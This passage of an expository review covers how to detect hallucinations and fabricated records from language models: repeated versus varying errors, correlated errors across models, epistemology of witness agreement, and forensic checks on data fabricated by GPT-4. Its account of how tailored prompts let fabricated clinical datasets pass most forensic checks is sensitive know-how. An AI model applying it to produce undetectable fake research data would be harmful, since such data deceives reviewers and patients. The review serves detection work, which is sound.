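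The researchers tested four scores on three benchmarks. For each score and benchmark, they compared the average for right answers with the average for wrong ones across the 16 models, then did the same for stable and unstable answers. At the 5% significance level, the scores distinguished stable from unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but right from wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, all four scores distinguished stable from unstable answers, but none distinguished right from wrong.

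Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these techniques detect consistency, not correctness. The TruthfulQA results strongly support this, but the six successes on the other two benchmarks, Med-HALT and Wiki-FACTOR, suggest that stability and correctness often go together. The researchers acknowledge that the test compares averages, so it cannot show how well a score would sort individual answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors sort individual answers, separately for repeated and varying errors. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. All other wrong answers count as inconsistent. They then measured how well each type of detector separated the two kinds of error from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets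 of short factual questions:

| Detector | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors very well but was about as good as guessing, or worse, on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that the wrong answers looked more trustworthy than the correct ones. This can happen because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation, whereas some of the correct answers varied. Its poor performance on these errors is therefore largely due to how they were selected. The other three detectors' weaker performance on self-consistent errors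 is more informative, since none of them compares samples.

The classifier in the last row learned from answers that another language model had graded against reference answers. Its scores on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when it also used the internal states of a second model given the same answer. Models' internal states therefore contain information that helps detect self-consistent errors, but the classifier needed graded examples to learn to use it.

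### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

If this pattern continues, errors that a model repeats when resampled will make up a growing share of all its errors. Suppose a small model makes 800 inconsistent errors and 400 repeated ones on a test, and a larger model makes 200 inconsistent errors and 400 repeated ones. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the share that resampling is likely to miss doubles from one third to two thirds. Resampling would then become less useful for detecting errors as models improved.

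The count can stay stable even if the errors change. A larger model might correct some repeated errors but settle on a single wrong answer to questions where the smaller model gave several. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be causes, but leave the question to future work. The models they tested date from 2024, so the trend is unproven for newer systems, many of which reason before they answer.

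The count of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues required 16 matching answers, but they drew the 15 samples at a temperature of only 0.5, which makes matches more likely. For example, if a model gives an invented date a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and gives each of ten alternatives 0.02, the date would appear in all 15 samples only 3.5% of the time at that temperature, but about 91% of the time at temperature 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent might therefore vary under the settings that Farquhar and colleagues used.

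### How common repeated errors are

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) estimated what proportion of wrong answers models repeat. They put short factual questions to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking each question three times. If none of the three answers contained the correct one, they counted the question as a hallucination. They called it a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers matched, and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but he plays football. In a Flickering case, when asked who composed "The Mission", the same model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors. The correct answer was Ennio Morricone.

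By this rule, LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 repeated themselves on 59% to 77% of the questions they got wrong, depending on the question set, while Dream did so on 16% to 30%. These figures cover wrong answers of every kind, including misconceptions copied from the training data, so they do not show how often the models repeated fabrications specifically.

The range also depends heavily on the definition of a repeated error, which differs greatly between studies:

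| Study | Answers per question | What varies | When an error counts as repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 16 | Random draw, at temperature 0.5 for 15 of the answers | All 16 have the same meaning |
| Darshan and colleagues | 3 | Random draw, at temperature 0.8 for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | At least two share enough words |
| Ganesh and colleagues | 10 to 50 | Prompt | Two random versions agree with a probability of at least 0.8 |

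Two matching answers out of three are weak evidence that a model strongly favors one answer. If a model gives three dates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that three attempts all differ is 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases, at least two match and the question counts as a Ghost. The semantic entropy example used the same distribution, and its score of 1.03 nats would suggest that the model was unsure.

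Darshan and colleagues' rule for matching answers also inflates the figures, because it can match answers that share words but differ in meaning. When they regrouped the answers, putting two together only if each implied the other, as Farquhar and colleagues had done, 15% to 47% of the questions changed category. The share of repeated errors fell to between 7% and 56%. For LLaDA on one question set, it fell from 65% to 20%.

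Three answers per question also give a noisy estimate. Darshan and colleagues drew 18 answers from LLaDA to each of 150 questions, and classifications based on three answers matched those based on all 18 for only about 79% of the questions it answered wrongly. Some repeated "errors" are not assertions. In their example of a Ghost from Llama 3.1, the model was asked the religion of St George's Cathedral and replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it could not determine the answer. Such replies were rare in the LLaDA and Dream answers that they checked for this.

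The differences between models are more reliable than the exact shares, because the models ranked in broadly the same order under both matching rules. Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream's answers all differed, and the reverse happened on only 17. When both were asked to name Charles Dickens's unfinished final novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times and Dream gave three different wrong answers.

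### The circularity in the raw result

Darshan and colleagues first measured how well disagreement among the three answers separates incorrectly answered questions from correctly answered ones. AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96 for Flickering errors but between 0.34 and 0.55 for Ghosts, which in most cases is no better than guessing.

This result is circular, as the researchers point out, because they sorted errors by agreement and then found that a measure of agreement worked better on one group than on the other. Three answers can all match, split two to one or all differ, so the proportion of pairs that disagree is 0, two thirds or 1. The Flickering group was defined as questions with three different answers, so its disagreement score is always 1. Ghosts score lower, also by definition. The statistic that defined the groups and the one that scored them had a correlation of between −0.94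 and −1.00.

To avoid using the same formula twice, they kept the groups fixed and replaced the disagreement score with measures of how much the full responses differed in wording and in meaning. Both new measures still detected Flickering errors better in all 12 combinations of models and question sets, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. The new measures also still compare the same three responses, and three replies of "baseball" will usually look more alike than replies naming three different sports, whatever formula measures the similarity.

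In a stricter test, the researchers used nine of LLaDA's 18 answers per question to classify each error and the other nine to score it, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On two of the three question sets, Flickering errors remained easier to detect in every split. On the third, PopQA, the average gap was only 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for meaning. Because the test classifies and scores errors on separate answers, chance matches in one set cannot explain the whole gap. The test does not show that Ghosts are hard to detect by other means, since a model that repeats an answer nine times is likely to repeat it in the next nine.

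Only one test did not compare answers. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its words over many steps. Each run leaves a trace of when the model filled in each word and how probable the word was beforehand. A detector that used only this trace from individual runs was still worse at recognizing Ghosts than Flickering errors. For LLaDA, the gap was about 0.1 and statistically significant on all three question sets. For Dream, it was significant on only one of the three.

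These results make it likely that repeated errors are harder to detect even by methods that don't compare answers, at least in LLaDA. They can still be detected to some degree, since the trace detector scored between 0.60 and 0.79 on Ghosts. The test cannot be repeated directly on most language models because they write one word after another and leave no such trace.

The split into two groups also explains why a detector can look good on one model and poor on another. If a proportion π of a model's errors are Ghosts, the detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average:

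AUROC = π × AUROC(Ghost) + (1 − π) × AUROC(Flickering)

On the TriviaQA question set, 77.4% of LLaDA's errors were Ghosts. Disagreement scored 0.506 on those and 0.963 on the rest, the Flickering errors, which gives 0.61 overall. Only 30.3% of Dream's errors were Ghosts, and disagreement scored 0.511 on those and 0.881 on the Flickering errors, which gives 0.77 overall. The detector was only slightly better on Dream's Ghosts and was worse on its Flickering errors, yet its overall score was much higher because Dream repeated its errors less often. The 0.790 average for semantic entropy may likewise hide a group of errors on which the method does little better than guessing.

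### The consistency dilemma

The counts of repeated errors come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and nearly all the questions have short answers. A fabricated transcript or delivery report contains many details, and its stability could be quite different. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested larger and newer systems, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. But it measured whether a model later judges that its own output meets the requirement it was produced for, which is a different kind of consistency.

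Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models for consistency in 3,951 evaluations, covering 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then has to solve the rewritten question. It counts as consistent if it chooses "none of the above". In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a soccer field and then, when asked to check the list, denied that they all applied. Neither test requires anyone to know the right answer.

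Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the scores were corrected for chance. If C is the rate at which a model agrees with itself and p is the rate expected from guessing, the corrected score is (C − p) / (1 − p). A model that agrees with itself 75% of the time on a yes-or-no test scores 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

The researchers then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed in earlier model outputs, such as giving sensible advice but omitting a safety warning. Models that were more consistent reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimate that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma because developers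 want a model's review of its own work to be consistent.

The evidence for the dilemma is thin. The analysis uses 440 combinations of models and medical concepts, but the pattern comes from differences between just ten models. Once Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for this, the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.036). It also weakened substantially when they left out one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model approves a correct answer that it supported with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve anything would do well on many of the consistency tests and might also let more mistakes through. They acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

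The finding is evidence against choosing a model for its consistency on the assumption that it will be more reliable. It does not help decide which of a model's answers to check, because within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes about it (p = 0.66).

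## What agreement between answers can prove

Suppose three assistants, each built on a different model, tell a customer that a parcel arrived on 12 March. The customer will probably take the match as confirmation. The reasoning is the same as for witnesses in court, and it has three premises:

- False answers scatter. There are many wrong dates, so assistants that are wrong will usually name different ones.
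- True answers converge. There is only one correct date, so assistants that know it will all name it.
- The answers are independent given the facts. Once someone knows whether the parcel arrived on 12 March, one assistant's answer gives no further clue to what another will answer.

If all three hold, agreement is strong evidence of truth.

### What three matching answers are worth

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an assistant asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. One such answer has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Three independent answers that agree have a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

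Now suppose there is a 0.5 chance that all three answers are copies of one source, such as the same web page. Copies always agree, so the three together are worth no more than one:

(0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8145 / 0.0505 ≈ 16

Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. The last column below assumes the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true.

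| Chance that the answers are copies | Likelihood ratio of three matching answers | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 367 | 97.6% |
| 5% | 124 | 93.2% |
| 50% | 16 | 64.2% |
| 100% | 9 | 50.0% |

Adding more assistants does not solve the problem. With a 0.5 chance of copying, ten unanimous answers have a likelihood ratio of about 12, lower than for three. Unanimity in a large group is a sign of copying, because ten independent assistants would all assert a true claim only 35% of the time, while ten copies would do so 90% of the time.

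The figure of 0.1 depends on how widely false answers scatter. Suppose an assistant gives the right date half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 50 wrong ones. It gives any particular wrong date with probability 0.01, so its answer has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If all its errors fall on 12 March, it gives that date half the time even when that date is wrong, and the ratio for "12 March" drops to 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

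### Lewis's witnesses and Wittgenstein's newspapers

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the argument in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in Olsson 2025, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). Lewis reasoned that a false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from, so false reports would tend to scatter. He also held that each report must have some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it.

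Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses could establish a claim even if no single report supported it on its own. He was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 showed that his argument fails under the usual definition of independence. A report that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratios of independent reports are multiplied together, so any number of such reports still leaves the probability unchanged.

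The result applies to the invented parcel. If every assistant's lookup returns nothing, each assistant is just as likely to name 12 March whether or not the parcel arrived that day. Three assistants might still all name that date by luck, but this would be equally unlikely whether the date was true or false, so their agreement is no evidence for it.

A customer usually doesn't know that the lookups failed, so they can take matching dates as evidence that the lookups worked, because working lookups would produce matching dates and failed ones would mostly produce different dates. But the customer is then giving each answer some credibility from the start, as Lewis required.

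In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks the memory by picturing the timetable. The picture can confirm the memory only if the picture is correct, and it comes from the same mind. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. Rerunning a model at temperature 0 is the closest equivalent to buying those copies. Asking three models that learned from the same web page is more like buying three newspapers that all printed the same news agency story. The common source is harder to notice in that case.

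### Whether coherence makes truth more likely

Lewis's condition leaves coherentists a weaker hope. Among independent reports that each have some credibility, a more coherent set may at least be more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) found counterexamples in pairs of three-claim stories. In each pair, one story is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other is more probable if they are more reliable. A measure of coherence based only on the stories must rank the pair the same way in both cases, so in one of them it will fail to rank the more probable story higher.

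Olsson's own theorem (2005) requires only two witnesses who report the same thing. It covers any measure that depends on the probability of what they report, which includes most measures of how striking an agreement is. For example, suppose two assistants agree on one of 100 equally likely dates for a parcel or, less strikingly, on one of four equally likely weeks. Each assistant either has the carrier's data and reports it correctly, or has no data and guesses at random.

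| Chance that each assistant has the data | Chance that the agreed date is right | Chance that the agreed week is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 89% |
| 1% | 4% | 27% |

The more striking agreement is more trustworthy when the assistants probably have the data and less trustworthy when they probably don't. The customer can't tell from the answers alone which is the case.

William Roche defends coherence in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010) by arguing that BonJour meant only that each report leaves its claim as likely to be false as true. A claim with a 10% chance of being true reaches exactly 50% after one answer with a ratio of 9, and 98.8% after three independent ones. On this reading BonJour was right, but only because each report alone raises the probability above 10%, which is the credibility Lewis asked for. Huemer later withdrew his 1997 refutation. He has shown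 that agreement can support a claim that neither report supports alone, under the different definitions of independence and lack of credibility that he now prefers. Olsson replies that the standard definition of independence has proved useful in many fields, and that Huemer has shown only that such cases are possible, not that agreement always helps.

Other defenders accept the theorems but limit their importance. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one, on nearly all the established measures of coherence. Jonah Schupbach and others argue that a fair comparison should hold more things fixed between the two sets. Olsson objects that holding enough fixed would make coherence lead to truth by definition, but he agrees with his opponents that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider a belief. The theorems leave coherence useful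 as a rule of thumb for checking a model's output, but they mean that its value depends on facts about the sources, which researchers can measure for language models.

### Whether models' false answers scatter

The best evidence for scatter comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the same problems independently, then took the most common answer. On 60 problems from the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the four never all agreed on a wrong answer. Liu also had one model produce 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On the 30 problems from 2024, the model's own most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. Choosing with the panel's answers raised this to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those solutions. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the panel also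 did significantly better on 674 olympiad problems.

Liu calls the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect such errors. In its simplest form, with M models, it is:

floor = (chance that all M models are wrong) × sᴹ

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. Four wrong models all give that answer 0.01% of the time if s is 0.1, and about 66% of the time if s is 0.9.

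The measured floor was 3.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the format, which forces wrong answers to coincide, but the format cannot fully explain it. If four models each picked at random among nine wrong options, all four would match only once in 729 times, so the models must have tended to pick the same options, or the answer key must sometimes be wrong.

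Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers on other multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%.

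A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong all agree. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items, or 5.7%. Asking when the parcel arrived is therefore a stronger test than asking whether it did, as is also true when one model is asked repeatedly.

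The Colombian benchmark also tests whether models converge on true answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but the majority answer was correct for only 84.3%, so the correct answer was often outvoted. The best single model did better than the majority, at 90.5%, but a user could not have identified it without the answer key.

### How many independent answers a panel provides

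Repeated samples from one model can vary independently around the same wrong answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that nobody has looked up. A model's repeated estimates varied almost independently around its average answer to each question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But that average was often wrong, and every sample shared its error. The agreement argument requires samples to be independent given the facts, but these were independent only given the model.

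Using different models did not remove the shared error. Across 105 pairs drawn from 15 models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous answers inflated this figure, but it was still 0.64 to 0.67 when the researchers reduced the influence of those questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers in the answer key changed the shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

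A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent answers. For k answers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten answers count as ten independent answers if their correlation, ρ, is 0, and as one if it is 1. For any ρ above 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many answers there are. In the Fermi study, estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates counted as 1.65 independent ones.

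In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, adding more models could never raise that number above about 2.6.

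The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If the models had voted independently with the same individual accuracy, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of all pairs, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%.

Kohli's test probably exaggerates the problem for factual records. The "correct" label was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the accuracy of the models' majority vote and what independent voting would achieve, but the sentences that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people. *Agreement Overstates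 Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten models used as judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern on a larger scale. Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more likely to share errors, but so were accurate models that had neither in common. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A customer who consulted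 both would have gained very little independent confirmation from their agreement.

### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second model can also review the first one's answer and judge whether it is right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. The paper measured "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the answers a reviewer accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the ones its reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

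Reviewers from a different family of models gave the largest gains, and models reviewing their own answers gave the smallest. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those it was reviewing, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were better at reviewing other families' work but not at reviewing their own. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the stronger models had already checked their own answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 1% to 2% of answers from older families.

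The type of task matters most for fabrications. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. A reviewer that can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still check a completed grid against the rules. There are no such rules for checking a birthday, and Lu and colleagues point out that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A reviewer without this knowledge can still catch an invented record that contradicts itself, such as a delivery dated before the order.

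The reviewer's ability matters as well as its independence. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions, including their own, to very difficult mathematical problems. All three found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, so using a different model as the reviewer did not make those errors easy to find.

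*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second opinion from the same model with one from a different model. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The two kinds of review caught partly different errors, since both found only 41% of the errors that either found.

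That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than the same-model reviews. Song's records of the same-model reviews are also only transcriptions made by an AI session, without the raw output. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song excluded that run because nobody could confirm that the text was genuine model output. The main result depends on the remaining same-model reviews, which are unverified.

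Checking with a different method may add as much as checking with a different model. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that breaks a solution into small rewriting steps and checks whether each is permitted. The researchers compared it with two model judges that assess whole solutions. At least one of the three methods erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two. A user could not necessarily have corrected the other 13, because that requires knowing which method to believe. A simpler rule was to accept a solution only if the step-by-step system and one judge both approved it. Accepted solutions were then right 95% to 96% of the time, four to five percentage points more than with any single method, but the rule accepted fewer than half of the solutions.

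### When a second model adds evidence

The strength of a second model's agreement as evidence is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it agrees when the first answer is right divided by the chance that it agrees when the first answer is wrong. Suppose the second model is right in 90% of the cases where the first is right, and wrong in 70% of the cases where the first is wrong. If two wrong models give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM, the second agrees with a wrong first answer 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.42, or about 2. If wrong answers match only 1% of the time, the ratio is about 129.

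Both calculations assume that the second model often knows the answer. For an obscure birthday, its agreement adds much only if it learned the date from a different source than the first model did. For a parcel, the second model needs its own working access to the carrier's data, and it should answer before it sees the first reply.

When models agree on a name that follows a naming convention, their agreement is weak evidence that the name is real, because different models can invent the same one. Comparison with a second model can still expose an error that the first repeats every time. For example, LLaDA kept giving the same wrong answer, while Dream gave several different answers.

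The rate at which two models share wrong answers varies so much between subjects that a figure from mathematics is a poor guide to delivery records or case law. Anyone relying on agreement has to measure this rate on similar questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

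## When fabricated records contradict other data

Data that a model did not produce can count against its output by contradicting it or by lacking an expected entry. In the parcel case, a carrier's entry that places the parcel at the depot would contradict the agent's report that it was delivered. If the carrier has no entry, the agent may have invented the delivery, but the carrier may also have lost the entry, or the customer may have mistyped the tracking number.

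A contradiction shows that one of the records is wrong, but not which one. If a driver delivered a parcel but forgot to scan it, a true report of the delivery would conflict with the database. The customer therefore has to consider how each record was made.

### When a missing entry is disproof

A missing entry is stronger evidence of invention when the register is more complete. Suppose a register lists a proportion c of all real items of some kind and no invented ones. A search for a real item then fails with probability 1 − c, while a search for an invented item always fails. The likelihood ratio of a failed search is therefore 1 / (1 − c) in favor of invention. The last column below assumes a 10% chance, before the search, that the model invented the item.

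| Share of real items in the register | Likelihood ratio of a failed search | Chance that the item is invented |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 90% | 10 | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 100% |

An item's absence from a register proves that the item does not exist only if the register is complete. Absence from a nearly complete register is strong evidence if the register covers items of that sort as well as it covers others. That is doubtful for fabrications, because models are more likely to invent details about obscure things, which an incomplete register is also more likely to omit. Citation indexes have this weakness, so a reference missing from one may still be real.

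Some registers are complete by definition, because an item comes into existence when someone enters it. For example, a limited company exists once the registrar has entered it, so searching the right register under the right name settles whether the company exists today, though it may not settle whether it existed last year.

### Why links between records matter

A false detail can only contradict a record that has some bearing on it. The carrier's scan, the van's location data, the depot's inventory and a door camera may all hold something about a delivery. Suppose each of these four linked records would expose a false delivery with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All four miss it with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so at least one exposes it 97% of the time. With k links that each expose a falsehood with probability q, the chance is:

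1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

One link gives 60% and two give 84%. With no links the chance is zero, however false the detail is.

Independence matters as much here as it does for agreement between models. If all four records copy the driver's scan, either all of them expose the falsehood or none do, so the chance of exposing it drops back to 60%.

More links also produce more false alarms. If each record conflicts with 60% of false deliveries and 5% of true ones, an alarm from a single check has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. Four checks raise at least one alarm for 97% of false deliveries but also for 19% of true ones, so the ratio falls to about 5. Anyone who runs many checks should therefore give most weight to conflicts that true records hardly ever produce, such as a delivery dated before the order.

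### The fake eye-surgery trial of 2023

Values within a single data set can also be linked. Each row of a clinical trial data set describes one patient, so the patient's name, sex, age, visit dates and test results have to be consistent.

In November 2023, a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare published a test of whether GPT-4 could fabricate a clinical trial. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the group asked for data on two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease of the cornea, and specified a difference between their results. GPT-4 produced data for 160 male and 140 female patients that favored one operation. A real trial with 77 participants had found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years. That finding did not refute the fabricated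 data, since two trials can disagree by chance.

The mismatches between columns were better evidence. The journal *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found names that did not fit the patients' sex and no correlation between eye measurements taken before and after surgery. Too many ages also ended in 7 or 8. A separate analysis, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, also found duplicated patient IDs, operations at weekends and no missing values, which its author considered impossible in real life.

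Reviewers disagreed about what counted as a contradiction. Wilkinson and Lu treated the lack of correlation between vision before and after surgery as a flaw, but according to the separate analysis, a high correlation would not be expected for this surgery. Reviewers can differ on the medical knowledge needed to judge the eye measurements, whereas spotting a misplaced name takes only everyday knowledge.

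Researchers also disagreed about how much better such data could get. Andrea Taloni, one of Giannaccare's co-authors, told Hanson, in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, that the group had used a simple prompt and that a fraudster could fix each flaw with further prompts. Wilkinson replied that every GPT data set he had seen would fail modest scrutiny. He thought most people who fake data lack skill and would not know what to ask for.

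### Newer tests of fabricated data sets

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 forensic checks, and 103 (33.9%) revealed signs of fabrication, including 12 mismatches between names and sex, 12 cases of first visits at weekends and nine errors in calculated ages. The researchers then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and had it produce 12 more data sets. This time only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%) were positive, and four of the new data sets passed as authentic.

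The formula for linked records roughly predicts this result. Each data set faced about 25 checks. If each check has a 0.046 probability of exposing a fake, a data set passes all 25 about 30% of the time, so three or four of the 12 should pass. At the original rate of 33.9%, a data set would pass all 25 about once in 30,000 attempts. The number of checks stayed the same, but the instructions made each one far less likely to expose a fake. Genuine data also fail some statistical tests, about one in 20 at the usual 5% threshold, so the number of failures may no longer distinguish such a fake from a real trial.

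The experiment supports Taloni's claim that prompting can remove the flaws. It does not refute Wilkinson's, because the people who wrote the instructions had just run the forensic analysis and so knew which flaws to remove.

Data can also pass a check on every row and still contain a false relation between columns. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for artificial records of 6,166 surgical patients. Researchers can use such data in place of confidential records, and the team did not intend to deceive. In the first data set, the body mass index in every row was correct for the height and weight. The researchers then supplied averages and spreads from a real hospital database for a second data set. Only body mass index, out of 13 parameters, differed significantly from the real data, averaging 23.60 instead of 23.32.

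The published figures suggest that the model generated uncorrelated heights and weights. Uncorrelated values with the stated averages and spreads would give an average body mass index of about 23.6, which matches the artificial data. Among real patients, taller people tend to weigh more, which lowers the average index and narrows its spread. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation for the index of about 5.2 in the artificial data and 3.6 in the real data. A reviewer would probably notice the problem by plotting height against weight, but not by recalculating each patient's index.

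Fabricated columns of data can also fit together too well. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write scripts that fabricated measurements of an electrical circuit, then compared them with measurements from the real circuit. The real measurements typically departed from Ohm's law, which links voltage, current and resistance, by about 0.006 ohms, because every instrument reading has some error. The fabricated ones departed from it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is the size of a computer's rounding error, so the script had evidently calculated one column from the others.

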